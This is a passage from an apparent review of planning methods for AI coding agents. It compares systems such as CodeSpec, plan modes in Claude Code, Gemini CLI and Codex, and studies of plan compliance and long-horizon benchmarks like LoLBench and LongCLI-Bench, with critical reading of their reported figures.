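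On ChainSWE, where the agent fixes several related bugs in one repository, StateHarness raised the share of bugs fixed from 35.1% to 39.5%. The agent also broke more tests that had previously passed, 23 compared with 16 without StateHarness. Runs took about 28% longer on ChainSWE and 38% longer on RefactorBench.

### CodeSpec's plans as executable checks

A dependency graph is less useful when the task is to add a feature, because much of the code that has to fit together doesn't exist yet and its connections still have to be designed. In *CodeSpec*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have a model design these connections and then turn the design into checks that a program can run.

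The model first splits the request into smaller requirements. For each one, it writes a chain

*c* = (*u*₁, *e*₁, *u*₂, *e*₂, …, *u*ₖ),

where each *u* is a piece of code to create or change, and each *e* is the evidence for connecting it to the next piece. The evidence has to include both a reason from the request and support from the repository, such as an existing call or a design pattern that similar features use.

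Suppose a shop wants discount codes. A new function `apply_discount` in `prices.py` should reduce the total, `cart.py` should call it, and `report.py` should show the reduced amount. CodeSpec would turn this chain of changes into two sets of checks.

| Set | Type of check | Possible check for the discount feature |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | A piece of code exists | `prices.py` defines `apply_discount` |
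| Architecture | Two pieces connect as planned | `cart.py` calls `apply_discount` |
| Architecture | Data gets from one piece to the next | The reduced total reaches `report.py` |
| Behaviour | Output | A 10% code reduces 50 to 45 |
| Behaviour | Boundary case | An unknown code leaves the total at 50 |
| Behaviour | Change of state | A single-use code no longer works after one order |

The agent then writes the feature, running the checks as it works, until all of them pass or it reaches its interaction limit. A failed check shows which piece or connection is missing, so the agent doesn't have to compare its code with a long design document.

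Wang and colleagues tested CodeSpec on FeatureBench, a set of feature requests for existing repositories, and ran every agent on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. One baseline, RTADev, writes an architecture design in ordinary language before it codes. The percentages below are the average share of required tests that passed, so partly finished features count toward them. The numbers in brackets are tasks resolved completely.

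| Agent | Lite, 30 tasks | Fast, 100 tasks | Full, 200 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeSpec | 70.7% (9) | 55.0% (17) | 49.9% (28) |
| RTADev | 65.3% (6) | 49.7% (15) | 46.1% (26) |
| Mini-SWE-Agent | 62.6% (7) | 49.6% (24) | 43.4% (25) |
| Claude Code | 59.8% (6) | 47.0% (14) | 41.1% (23) |
| OpenHands | 60.0% (6) | 41.4% (10) | 37.1% (18) |

CodeSpec passed the highest share of tests on all three sets. Its lead in finished features is much smaller. It resolved 28 of the 200 tasks, and RTADev resolved 26. Wang and colleagues write that CodeSpec also resolved the most tasks on every set, but in their results for Fast, Mini-SWE-Agent resolved 24 and CodeSpec 17. The 24 may be a misprint, since Mini-SWE-Agent resolved only 25 tasks on the full set, which is twice as large.

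The scores are also fairly uncertain. On the full set, each percentage has a standard deviation of about 2.8 points. If the errors were independent, the difference between CodeSpec and RTADev would have a standard deviation of about 4 points, slightly more than the difference. All the agents worked on the same tasks, so a task-by-task comparison might give a clearer answer, but the paper doesn't include one. CodeSpec cost $0.16 per task on the full set, compared with $0.15 for RTADev and $0.09 for Mini-SWE-Agent, the simplest agent, so some of its lead over the simpler agents may come from extra computation.

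With GPT-5.4 mini on the 30 Lite tasks, CodeSpec passed 54.7% of the tests and OpenAI's Codex passed 51.7%. RTADev came last with 45.9%, so designing in ordinary language gave no advantage with that model.

The researchers then removed parts of CodeSpec, again on the Lite tasks with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

| Version | Tests passed (%) | Tasks resolved, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 70.7 | 9 |
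| No architecture checks | 66.6 | 7 |
| No evidence for the connections | 64.8 | 6 |
| No behaviour checks | 64.0 | 6 |
| No checks of either kind | 62.6 | 7 |

Every removal lowered the score, although each figure has a standard deviation of five or six points. The version in the bottom row has the same score, cost and number of resolved tasks as Mini-SWE-Agent, so it probably had no design. If so, that row shows the effect of removing the plan and the checks together.

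In another comparison, the researchers gave the agent the same chains as text instead of turning them into executable checks. This made little difference on tasks with short instructions. With instructions of 3,000 to 5,000 words, the executable version passed 71.8% of the tests and the text version 43.8%. The gap is large, but it comes from a subset of 30 tasks. A 14-point gap in runs of more than 200 turns is harder to interpret, because the number of turns depends partly on how well the agent is doing.

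Much of CodeSpec's benefit probably comes from checking. The agent scored four points higher with behaviour checks alone than with no checks, and 1.4 points higher with architecture checks alone. The behaviour checks are essentially tests that the agent writes before the code, and a developer could ask any agent to write tests first. These checks are also less independent than the repository's own tests. If the agent writes a check that applies a discount code before tax when the user wanted it after tax, its code will probably make the same mistake, and the check will pass.

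CodeSpec can also work in an empty repository, where it first creates a skeleton and then uses the code written so far as evidence. On 104 such tasks from NL2Repo-Bench, it passed 46.6% of the tests, five percentage points more than Claude Code. On the largest projects, with over 4,000 lines of code, the lead was about one point.

### Plan modes and task lists in current tools

The planning features in commercial coding agents are simpler than either of these systems. In a plan mode, the agent explores the repository and writes a plan but normally cannot edit the source code. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code can read files and run commands to explore, but its edits are blocked until the user approves the plan, unless the user has allowed permissions to be bypassed in that session. The user can edit the plan in a text editor or tell Claude to keep planning.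 In the rename task, a developer who remembers how `report.py` works could add it to the plan before approving it.

Google added a similar mode to its coding agent, Gemini CLI, in March 2026 (Kipruto, Wotherspoon and Lyalin, 2026, *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI*). The agent can pause its research to ask the user a question, and it can read sources outside the repository, such as a database schema. It also uses stronger models for planning, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, so differences between results with and without plan mode may be partly due to the change of model. Kipruto and colleagues give no figures on whether the mode improves the finished code.

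OpenAI and Anthropic give different advice on when to plan. OpenAI's *Best practices* suggests Plan mode for difficult tasks. It also suggests that users with only a rough idea ask Codex to interview them and challenge their assumptions. For longer work, they can have Codex follow a template in a file called `PLANS.md`. Anthropic's *Claude Code plan mode as the default starting point*, a lesson in a course for engineers, recommends routinely starting sessions in plan mode. Its main argument is that a colleague can correct a written plan before any code exists, whereas without one, reviewers first see the finished change.

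A task list serves a different purpose, because the agent maintains it while working. Snowflake's *Agent mode and Plan mode* describes a coding agent that, in agent mode, starts on the task immediately and can manage its work with a to-do list. Its plan mode is read-only and produces a plan for the user to approve. Like CodePlan's plan graph, the to-do list tracks unfinished work, but no impact rules add items to it, so if the model overlooks a caller, the list will omit that caller.

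An optional setting in Claude Code lets the user clear the planning conversation when approving a plan. This frees context space, but the agent loses much of what it learned while exploring, except what it wrote in the plan. CodePlan's edits went wrong when GPT-4 was not given the reasons for them. A current agent can reread the files, but it would still be sensible for a plan to include the reason for each edit as well as its location.

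Few of these plans end up in public repositories. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) reports that a search of 36,710 GitHub projects found 85 plan files in 10 repositories, with more than three-quarters of the files in one repository. The plans most often listed the implementation steps, the files to change and the tests to run. Most plan files appeared in only one commit, so developers did not update them in the repository as the code changed.

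CodePlan updates its plan after every edit, and its program makes sure the model looks at each pending block. In Claude Code, the agent leaves plan mode and starts editing when a user approves the plan. The model then largely determines how closely the agent follows it.

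## Whether coding agents follow their plans, and whether that helps

When an agent fails despite having a plan, the cause may be the kind of plan, its content or how the agent carried it out. The following examples show how each could make the rename from `get_price` to `unit_price` fail.

| Failure | In the rename | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong kind of plan | The agent commits to a fixed list of edits and can't add `report.py` after the tests fail | A plan that the agent can revise |
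| Bad plan | The planner doesn't search for callers, so its plan lists only `prices.py` | Exploring before planning |
| Good plan, not followed | The plan lists `cart.py`, but the agent never edits it | Reminders, or a program that works through the list |

The resolved rate does not distinguish between these or show whether a successful agent followed a plan, so researchers have to examine the agent's actions as well as the result to find out whether plans matter. *AgentLens* examines runs of OpenHands, another coding agent, and classifies 10.7% of the passing runs as "Lucky Passes", in which the agent retried blindly, skipped verification or worked in a disordered way.

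### A score for compliance

In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues studied SWE-agent, whose default instructions contain a plan for fixing a reported bug.

1. Navigation: find and read the relevant code.
2. Reproduction: write a test that fails because of the bug.
3. Patch: edit the code.
4. Validation: test the edited code with that test and new ones.

People wrote this plan, and it is the same for every issue. Nothing forces the agent to follow it. The researchers wrote a program that labels each action with a phase. On a sample of 320 actions, its labels almost always matched those of two human annotators.

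They then scored each run on three measures. Let Φ be the set of phases in the plan and *R* the set of phases that occur in the run. Then

coverage = |Φ ∩ *R*| / |Φ|,

fidelity = |Φ| / |Φ ∪ *R*|,

and order is the share of the plan's phases that first occur in the right sequence relative to one another. Plan compliance is the geometric mean of the three:

compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3).

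In one run, the agent started with reproduction at step 1, then moved to navigation at step 5, the patch at step 8 and validation at step 10. The plan put navigation before reproduction, so the first occurrences in the plan's order are 5, 1, 8, 10. The longest increasing sequence is 1, 8, 10, which covers three of the four phases, so the order score is 3/4. The agent went through all four phases and no others, so coverage and fidelity are both 1. Compliance is (1 × 3/4 × 1)^(1/3) ≈ 0.91. The agent kept rewriting its test before it had read the code, and its patch did not fix the bug.

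The formula gives these scores for four possible runs.

| Run | Coverage | Order | Fidelity | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four phases in order | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The same, plus the repository's existing tests | 1 | 1 | 4/5 | 0.93 |
| Reproduction before navigation | 1 | 3/4 | 1 | 0.91 |
| Navigation and patch only | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.63 |

Skipping a phase lowers the score twice, through coverage and order. Liu and colleagues consider running the existing tests a useful habit, but it also lowers the score because the standard plan mentions only new tests. The score therefore measures how closely an agent follows its instructions, and an agent can do better work but score lower.

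The four models departed from the plan in different ways. Devstral-small, a model trained for coding, followed the plan's order but added phases of its own. GPT-5 mini often skipped the reproduction phase, especially on easier issues. DeepSeek-V3 rarely did anything outside the plan but often left out phases or changed their order, and DeepSeek-R1 complied least.

Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1 had significantly higher compliance with the plan in runs that fixed the bug. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5 mini showed no significant difference, and GPT-5 mini's failed runs were if anything slightly more compliant. GPT-5 mini followed the plan more closely on hard issues, which it was also more likely to get wrong. Since difficulty can affect both compliance and success, a correlation between them is weak evidence about whether following the plan helps.

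### What happened when the plan changed

Changing the plan is a better test. Liu and colleagues ran each model on 497 issues from SWE-bench Verified with the standard plan and with each of seven alternatives.

| Change to the standard plan | Effect on the number of issues resolved |
|---|---|
| No plan | Small drops for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, large drops for both DeepSeek models |
| Reproduction removed | Drops for all four models |
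| Validation removed | A large drop for GPT-5 mini, a slight one for DeepSeek-V3; DeepSeek-R1 did worst |
| Existing tests added at the start and end | Minimal drops for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, a larger one for DeepSeek-V3; very few resolved by DeepSeek-R1 |
| Summary of the changes added | Most models behaved much as before |
| Patch moved before reproduction | DeepSeek-V3 went from 191 to 196; moderate drops for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small |
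| Standard plan repeated every five steps | Gains for all four models |

GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small lost the least without a plan, and their own habits resembled it, since they still went through most of the standard phases. Without the plan, the DeepSeek models mostly read some code, edited it and stopped, so the plan included steps they would otherwise have left out. Even DeepSeek-R1, which followed the plan least, resolved far fewer issues without it.

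Reminders are the easiest of these changes to make. As a run gets longer, code and error messages fill the context and the original instructions become a smaller part of it. Repeating the plan puts it back in the recent text. With reminders, compliance rose only for DeepSeek-V3 and stayed about the same for the other three models, although those models also resolved more issues. Liu and colleagues found that reminders kept agents from wandering into unrelated directories. The compliance score would not reflect most of that improvement, because it counts reading an irrelevant file as navigation.

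### Why a poor plan can do worse than none

Liu and colleagues conclude that an incomplete plan is worse than none. The behavior of GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small offers the clearest explanation. Both often wrote a test to reproduce the bug when they had no plan, but did so less consistently when given a plan that omitted only this phase. The models seem to have treated the plan as complete and skipped a useful step because it wasn't listed. GPT-5 mini also relied heavily on validation, which let it detect a wrong patch and try again before submitting.

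Adding a phase to a plan can hurt an agent by distracting it from the main task. When the plan started with running the existing tests, the long output led DeepSeek-V3 to set up the test environment and interpret irrelevant results instead of finding the bug.

The results for DeepSeek-R1 are much weaker evidence. When reproduction was removed from the plan, the model produced malformed tool calls in 349 cases, about 70% of the issues. It wrote the calls as ordinary text, which the harness could not execute, and the run ended after repeated errors. The same problem ended most of its runs under the plan without validation, and it persisted when the plan included existing tests. Liu and colleagues suggest that changing the plan destabilised the model's tool use. This may be true, but an agent whose tool calls don't run will fail with any plan, so these results can't show that one sequence of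 phases is better than another.

DeepSeek-V3 is a partial exception to the claim. Its performance fell a lot when the researchers removed the whole plan but only a little when they removed validation, so an incomplete plan was better than none for this model. The evidence for the claim therefore comes mainly from GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small.

### How much of the difference is chance

The same agent with the same plan does not always solve the same issues. Liu and colleagues ran the standard plan three times on 497 issues and called an issue stable if the outcome was the same each time. The table also shows how many issues each model failed to solve with a plan but solved without one.

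| Model | Issues with changing outcomes | Solved only without a plan | Of these, stable issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 96 (19%) | 34 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 174 (35%) | 23 | 4 |
| Devstral-small | 189 (38%) | 28 | 16 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 210 (42%) | 11 | 7 |

Of the 34 issues that GPT-5 mini at first seemed to solve only without a plan, it had solved 30 in at least one of the three runs with the plan. DeepSeek-V3's gain from reordering also disappears on the stable issues, where its success rate fell from 38.3% to 38%.

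Even the stable cases may be partly due to chance. An agent with a 30% chance of solving an issue fails three times in a row about 34% of the time (0.7³), and the issue then counts as stably unsolved. The other plans apparently ran only once, since three runs of every setting would have required over 47,000 runs instead of 21,120. Devstral-small also solved 19 stable issues only when the plan left out validation. The agents had still validated their patches in such cases, so Liu and colleagues attribute them to remaining randomness. This makes it hard to be confident about the 16 issues it solved only without a plan.

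Liu and colleagues found that on some issues that were easier without the plan, the agent had followed the plan's instruction to reproduce the bug but had written a wrong test, and then kept changing its patch to satisfy that test. Without the plan, it skipped the test and wrote a correct patch. The researchers suspect that the model may have seen the solution in training and that the plan led it away from that solution.

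They repeated the experiment on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of issues chosen to overlap less with training data. Compliance was 13% lower on average. The DeepSeek models spent most of their effort reading and patching and often never reached validation. Agents also tended to give up early on reproducing the issue and to check their patches with existing tests.

This comparison covers only 31 issues, because the models solved almost none of the others. The researchers kept issues that at least one model had solved with the standard plan, which favours that plan over the alternatives. The lower compliance is evidence of how agents behave on harder tasks, but the sample is a poor basis for ranking plans.

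### Plans that agents write for themselves

A general workflow cannot name the files to change. *Self-Abstraction from Grounded Experience for Plan-Guided Policy Refinement* (2025) describes SAGE, a method for producing a more specific plan. The agent attempts the task once, condenses what it learned into a short plan with the key steps, dependencies and constraints, and uses that plan on its next attempt. With GPT-5, SAGE performed 7.2% better than Mini-SWE-Agent, though some of the gain may come from the extra attempt.

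In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) studied plans that agents write before they start. They tested three open models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma 4 26B, on household tasks from ALFWorld, web-browsing tasks from WebArena and Mind2Web, and all 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. The model first picked one of four planning modes.

- Predefined: the agent writes a fixed list of steps and never revises it.
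- Sequential: the agent carries out one step at a time and may revise the rest after each result.
- Hierarchical: an orchestrator splits the task into subgoals and hands them to workers.
- Search: the agent writes up to four competing plans and tries each from a fresh start. A judge model then picks the run that looks best, without knowing which runs succeeded.

In one condition, the agent received its plan as text and then worked in an ordinary step-by-step loop. The researchers checked whether its actions matched every step of the plan in order, allowing extra actions in between.

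| Runs that kept the plan's structure (%) | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 27.4 | 23.7 | 21.5 |
| Mind2Web | 44.6 | 36.1 | 28.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 25.4 | 23.5 | 12.1 |
| WebArena | 67.9 | 42.2 | 61.4 |

In their abstract, Oota and colleagues give a range of 22–45% for the first three benchmarks. The table's lowest figure is 12.1%, for Gemma 4 on SWE-bench Verified, so the range should be 12–45%.

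Agents kept to short plans more often than to long ones. On ALFWorld, Qwen3.6 preserved 36.5% of plans with four or five steps, 9.5% of those with six or seven, and 1.2% of those with eight to ten. On SWE-bench Verified, the corresponding figures were 22.3%, 13.6% and 5.9%.

Part of this decline comes from compounding, because a run counts as a failure if it misses even one step. An agent with a constant 80% chance of following each step would fully carry out 41% of four-step plans but only 11% of ten-step plans. The decline on ALFWorld is steeper than that, so agents may also lose track of longer plans. But the longer plans there were often hierarchical, so the effects of length and structure are hard to separate.

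Plan length doesn't explain the high figures for WebArena either. Oota and colleagues describe its plans as short, averaging 3.3 to 3.8 steps, but their table lists averages of 5.1 to 6.7, which would make them at least as long as the plans for SWE-bench Verified. The kind of task, or the rules for matching actions to steps, must also matter.

Matching actions to specific steps is also much less certain than sorting them into four broad phases. On 100 ALFWorld runs, two human annotators agreed only 71% of the time on whether the agent had preserved the plan, and the program's agreement with each of them was about as weak. The plan-following percentages are good enough to show that agents often depart from a written plan, but small differences between models don't mean much.

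### When the program enforces the plan

In another condition, the plan wasn't just text, because a program carried out the mode the model chose. For a hierarchical plan, for example, the program sent each subgoal to a worker in turn. Oota and colleagues also ran every mode on every task. These are the results for DeepSeek-V4.

| Success rate (%) | ALFWorld | WebArena | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
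| No written plan | 44.0 | 45.5 | 38.4 |
| Plan given as text | 48.0 | 47.2 | 36.0 |
| Predefined, enforced | 55.6 | 37.2 | 37.2 |
| Sequential, enforced | 63.3 | 38.9 | 39.5 |
| Hierarchical, enforced | 84.0 | 53.7 | 44.2 |
| Search, enforced | 91.8 | 58.0 | 40.0 |
| Mode chosen by the model, enforced | 72.1 | 46.0 | 41.5 |
| Best-looking of three runs without a plan | 52.6 | 45.2 | 41.0 |

Oota and colleagues report that enforcing the plan almost doubled the success rate on ALFWorld, from 48% to 92%, and raised it on SWE-bench Verified from 36% to 44%. Both comparisons use the mode that performed best on each benchmark. When the model chose the mode, the success rate was 72% on ALFWorld and about 42% on SWE-bench Verified. The text plan is a weak baseline on SWE-bench Verified because it did worse than no plan. Compared with the agent that had no written plan, the best mode gained 5.8 points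 there and the model's own choice gained about three.

Enforcement alone did not always improve results. On WebArena, the predefined and sequential modes did worse than no plan. On Mind2Web, no enforced mode beat the 5.8% that DeepSeek-V4 achieved without one.

Some of the gains may come from extra computation. Hierarchical and search modes generally used more tokens than the others, mainly because they called the model more often. Search often made the most calls, but hierarchical execution used more tokens per call. More computation did not always mean better results: with DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.6 on ALFWorld, search solved more tasks than hierarchical execution while using fewer tokens in total.

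Search also makes several attempts at each task, 3.35 on average. The bottom row of the table shows a control for this, in which the agent ran three times without a plan and the same judge chose among the runs. DeepSeek-V4 then scored 52.6% on ALFWorld, compared with 91.8% with search. A perfect judge would have raised the control score to 60.0%. Search had a much smaller advantage for Qwen3.6, which scored 66.4% with the judge, 75.8% with perfect selection and 79.6% with search. Varied plans therefore produced better attempts on ALFWorld than repeated runs without a plan.

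On SWE-bench Verified, with both models, three runs without a plan did slightly better than search. They came within about three points of hierarchical execution, the best mode. The two approaches don't use equal compute, since hierarchical execution does not run the whole task three times, but the result shows that extra attempts alone can recover a good part of the gain from hierarchical execution.

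It is also unclear whether hierarchical execution worked because the agent kept to its plan. On SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek-V4's hierarchical plans averaged 13.7 units, and the agent completed about two of them. It finished the whole plan in 0.5% of tasks. In sequential mode it completed all of its revised plans but resolved fewer issues. The enforced executors differ from the ordinary loop in more than the order of steps. For instance, they divide the work among model calls differently. Oota and colleagues did not test these differences separately, so their results are stronger evidence for particular executors than for enforcement in general.

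The two studies found different effects from giving a model a plan as text. All four models in *From Plan to Action* did worse without the standard plan. In the later study, a text plan on SWE-bench Verified lowered DeepSeek-V4's score by 2.4 points, raised Qwen3.6's by 4.4 and made no difference to Gemma 4's. The source of the plan may explain the different results. The standard plan includes advice from people, such as writing a failing test first, that a model might not think of, while a model's own plan contains only what it already knows or has inferred from the task.

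### Choosing the mode and judging the plan

The best kind of plan varied by benchmark. Search worked best for DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.6 on ALFWorld and WebArena, while hierarchical execution worked best for all three models on SWE-bench Verified. However, the models were not good at choosing the right kind of plan for individual tasks.

To test whether models matched modes to tasks, Oota and colleagues randomly shuffled each model's choices among the tasks, keeping the number of times it had chosen each mode the same. If a model had matched them well, shuffling should have lowered its success rate. On SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek-V4 scored 41.5% with its own choices and 40.6% with shuffled ones. On ALFWorld, it did slightly better with shuffled choices, scoring 74.5% compared with 72.1%. The model's own choices had no reliable advantage in any of the ten combinations of model and benchmark.

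Letting DeepSeek-V4 think before it chose a mode lowered its ALFWorld score from 72.1% to 65.6%. Giving it examples of tasks paired with suitable modes then raised the score to 81.2%, but using search for every task scored 91.8%. On SWE-bench Verified, the examples added at most 2.7 points.

Choosing a mode for each task may gain little. DeepSeek-V4 would resolve 55.2% of SWE-bench Verified if someone could pick the best mode for each issue in hindsight. With hierarchical execution alone, it resolved 53.8% when given three attempts at each issue and needing only one success. Across the benchmarks, perfect choice beat three attempts with the best single mode by at most 2.7 points. A developer who finds a mode that suits a type of task could therefore use it for all tasks of that type and lose little.

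Bad plans are harder to identify than badly chosen modes. A judge model rated each ALFWorld plan from 0 to 3 for qualities such as completeness and feasibility, but the ratings barely correlated with success (never above about 0.18). DeepSeek-V4's sequential plans and text plans both averaged 2.84, but the agent completed about 64% of tasks with sequential plans and 48% with text plans. Its search plans averaged 2.53 and led to the most successes.

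The content of a plan may still matter. Most of DeepSeek-V4's plans scored near the top of the scale, so the ratings did little to distinguish them. The judge also rated each plan before execution, and a plan to take a mug from the countertop can be clear, complete and feasible but still fail because the mug is in a cabinet.

### When an agent should depart from its plan

If the agent discovers that the mug is in the cabinet, it should change the plan, but the predefined executor does not allow this. In the rename example, the executor would follow its plan perfectly and leave `report.py` broken, while an agent that departed from the plan to edit `report.py` would finish the task.

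Liu, Dehghan and colleagues observed similar departures from the plan. When they moved the patching step ahead of reproducing the bug, Devstral-small still reproduced the bug first. This lowered its order score, but a failing test gives the agent evidence of what to fix before it edits anything. GPT-5 mini tended to skip reproduction when the issue description already made the bug easy to find. When a wrong reproduction test trapped the agent in a cycle of failed patches, the agent would have done better to abandon the test than to keep following the plan.

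Skipping validation because the context has grown long is different, since nothing the agent has learned makes the check unnecessary. A compliance score treats this lapse much like a sensible change. One way to distinguish them is to have the agent explicitly revise the plan before departing from it, then compare its actions with the new version. Oota and colleagues take this approach in the instructions for their adherence judge. The harness could still require a few steps, such as running the tests before submission, but let the agent change the edits that come before them.

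## Where planning breaks down on long software tasks

A typical fix in SWE-bench Verified changes about 25 lines in two files. A larger change gives a plan more chances to go wrong, because the planner has to work out what the request means for a system too big to read in full. *Lolbench* (Peng, Wu et al., 2026) tests agents on changes of this kind. In one task, the agent has to replace the parser of CPython, the standard Python implementation, with one of a different type. It receives the code from before the change and a written proposal that explains why the developers want a new parser and roughly how it should work. The agent still has to find out which other parts of CPython rely on the old one.

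### From a proposal to finished code

The benchmark, LoLBench, dates from September 2026 and has 100 such tasks from 29 open-source systems, which average 2.4 million lines of code. The average proposal has about 5,000 words, and the developers who implemented it changed about 5,500 lines in 65 files. Some very large changes pull these averages up, and the median change is about 2,800 lines in 39 files. The proposals rarely specify where to work, naming on average only 7% of the classes that the change involves.

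Each agent gets one attempt of up to six hours, without internet access. To resolve a task, it has to pass hidden tests of the new behaviour without breaking tests that passed before. The hidden tests use the software from the outside, so an agent can organise its code differently from the developers. To strengthen these tests, Peng and colleagues generated 1,688 subtly wrong versions of the developers' solutions and added tests until the suites caught 96% of them, up from 61%.

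Six models in up to five harnesses made 28 agents. The table shows each model's best result.

| Model | Best harness | Tasks resolved, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code, Mini-SWE-Agent | 14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenCode, Mini-SWE-Agent | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | Mini-SWE-Agent | 5 |
| MiniMax M3 | Claude Code | 3 |
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Code, OpenCode, Pi | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | OpenCode, Pi | 1 |

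The median agent resolved 2% of the tasks. Opus 5 in Claude Code passed 52.7% of the tests for new behaviour but completed only 26.3% of the sections in the proposals, so it often built only part of what the developers had asked for. Eight of the 14 tasks it resolved were in Python, although only a quarter of the benchmark's tasks are. With one attempt at each of 100 tasks, a score of 14% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and the differences among the other five models are too small to rank them. None of the 28 agents used Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2, which may well do better.

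### What the failure attribution measures

Peng and colleagues analysed the logs of the failed attempts and divided each failure among seven phases of the work. Fixed rules detect 18 kinds of failure, such as a final edit with no test after it. Another six kinds, all of them misunderstandings of the request or planning mistakes, require judgement, and a language model (GPT-5.6 Luna) looks for those. Each finding has a confidence *c*, which is 1 if the confidence is high and 0.6 if it is medium. The researchers discard anything weaker. A failed task counts as one unit, which its *m* findings share in proportion to their confidence:

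share of finding *i* = *c*ᵢ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₘ).

Suppose an agent edits only some of the files that the developers changed. A rule flags this as a localization failure with high confidence, and the language model flags a flawed plan with moderate confidence. Localization then gets 1/1.6 = 0.625 units and planning gets 0.6/1.6 = 0.375. Adding up the units for each agent and averaging over all 28 gives the following figures.

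| Phase | Average units | Most common failures | Detected by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the request | 5.6 | Doing too little or too much | Language model |
| Task planning | 5.2 | A plan that cannot meet the request | Language model |
| Code localization | 30.9 | Reaching some of the relevant files and modules but missing others | Rules |
| Code editing | 25.3 | Wrong or missing changes in relevant code | Rules |
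| Testing | 14.0 | No recognised test of the change | Rules |
| Repair | 11.4 | Untested repairs; repeated attempts that don't work | Rules |
| Tool use | 0.4 | Wrong file paths and failed calls | Rules |

Agents averaged 92.8 failed attempts with a usable log, of which localization accounts for a third and planning for about 6%.

The method detects localization failures much more easily than planning failures, so this result does not mean that the plans were mostly sound. Editing only some of the files that the developers changed is enough to suggest a localization failure. When a change involves dozens of files, nearly any unfinished attempt will do that. So will an attempt that follows a different but reasonable design and fails for some other reason.

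The language-model judge must cite specific steps in the log to report a planning failure. It doesn't see the developers' solution or whether the attempt succeeded. It must answer "none" whenever the planning looks adequate, and lower its confidence when the agent's reasoning is hidden. A plan that omits an important module can easily look adequate when the judge has no evidence that the module matters. The whole failure may then be counted as a localization, editing or testing failure, even if the omission caused it.

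Much of the planning figure probably comes from agents that openly decided to do less than the proposal asked. Under the judge's instructions, an agent that announces a subset or "minimal" version of the work has misjudged the scope and usually has a flawed plan as well. That would explain why the understanding and planning figures are nearly equal for most agents. Claude Code with DeepSeek V4 Flash, for instance, has 11.2 units for understanding and 10.5 for planning. Plain misreadings of a requirement are rare, at no more than one unit per agent.

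Peng and colleagues call the attribution a diagnostic estimate and note that another judge might divide the failures differently. A simpler count supports the finding about missed files. Depending on the agent, they opened 46% to 86% of the existing files that the developers had changed, and edited 37% to 65%. The agents therefore missed some edits because they never found the file, and missed others even though they had read it. A change-impact analysis like CodePlan's could find some of these places, but only after the agent has made an edit for the analysis to follow.

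### Whether the agents lacked a plan or the knowledge for one

Three agents also tried the tasks when given a file tree and a specification of the functions and classes the finished code should offer. Peng and colleagues derived both from the developers' solution.

| Tasks resolved (%) | Proposal only | With file tree and interfaces |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 in Claude Code | 14 | 34 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 3 | 25 |
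| DeepSeek V4 Flash in OpenCode | 1 | 17 |

Extra computation can't explain the first two gains, because the cost per task fell slightly. DeepSeek's cost rose from $0.5 to $0.9.

Part of the extra help was knowledge about the existing system, such as where the relevant code is, which an agent could in principle have found by searching. The rest was design decisions, such as which new files to create and what each function should accept, and making those decisions is a large part of planning. Because the experiment supplied both at once, the gain of 16 to 22 points shows that the agents lacked something a good plan would contain, but not which part. Even with this help, the best agent failed on two-thirds of the tasks.

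*LongCLI-Bench* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, February 2026) identifies planning and execution as the bottleneck. The benchmark has 20 programming tasks that would take an expert more than 1,000 minutes on average. The researchers started with about 1,000 university assignments and real workflows and removed those that Codex already handled well, which partly explains the low scores. Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 in Claude Code each scored 16.7%, the highest result, and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 15.0%.

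The researchers then gave two agents a plan from a person, without any code. They compared this with letting each agent revise its solution over several rounds using test results, and with letting it ask a person for guidance up to three times.

| Pass rate (%) and minutes per task | GPT-5.3-Codex | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 15.0 (9 min) | 16.7 (18 min) |
| Test results over several rounds | 40.0 (27 min) | 55.0 (44 min) |
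| Human plan | 41.7 (11 min) | 58.3 (15 min) |
| Human guidance on request | 45.0 (26 min) | 58.3 (40 min) |
| Human plan and guidance | 50.0 (22 min) | 61.7 (35 min) |

The plan worked about as well as the test results and took less than half the time. Feng and colleagues say that the plan outperformed the test results, but across 20 tasks, each run three times, the difference was one run for GPT-5.3-Codex and two for Opus 4.6.

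This is good evidence that the right plan helps. But whoever writes such a plan probably knows how to solve the task, and every task in LongCLI-Bench comes with a human solution, so the plan could contain much the same kind of knowledge as LoLBench's file trees. Neither study gave an agent the same facts without a plan, or asked it to write its own plan from those facts. The two papers describe the bottleneck differently, but their experiments are similar and don't settle which description is right.

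*FeatureBench* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) normally gives the agent exact interfaces for the feature it has to write. On a subset of 30 tasks, removing the interfaces lowered GPT-5.1-Codex from 20.0% to 16.7% and Gemini 3 Pro from 10.0% to 3.3%, a loss of one task and two tasks respectively. Showing the agents the tests raised their scores to 63.3% and 60.0%. The tests may have helped both by showing what the code must do and by letting the agents check their work. The agents received no plan in either experiment.

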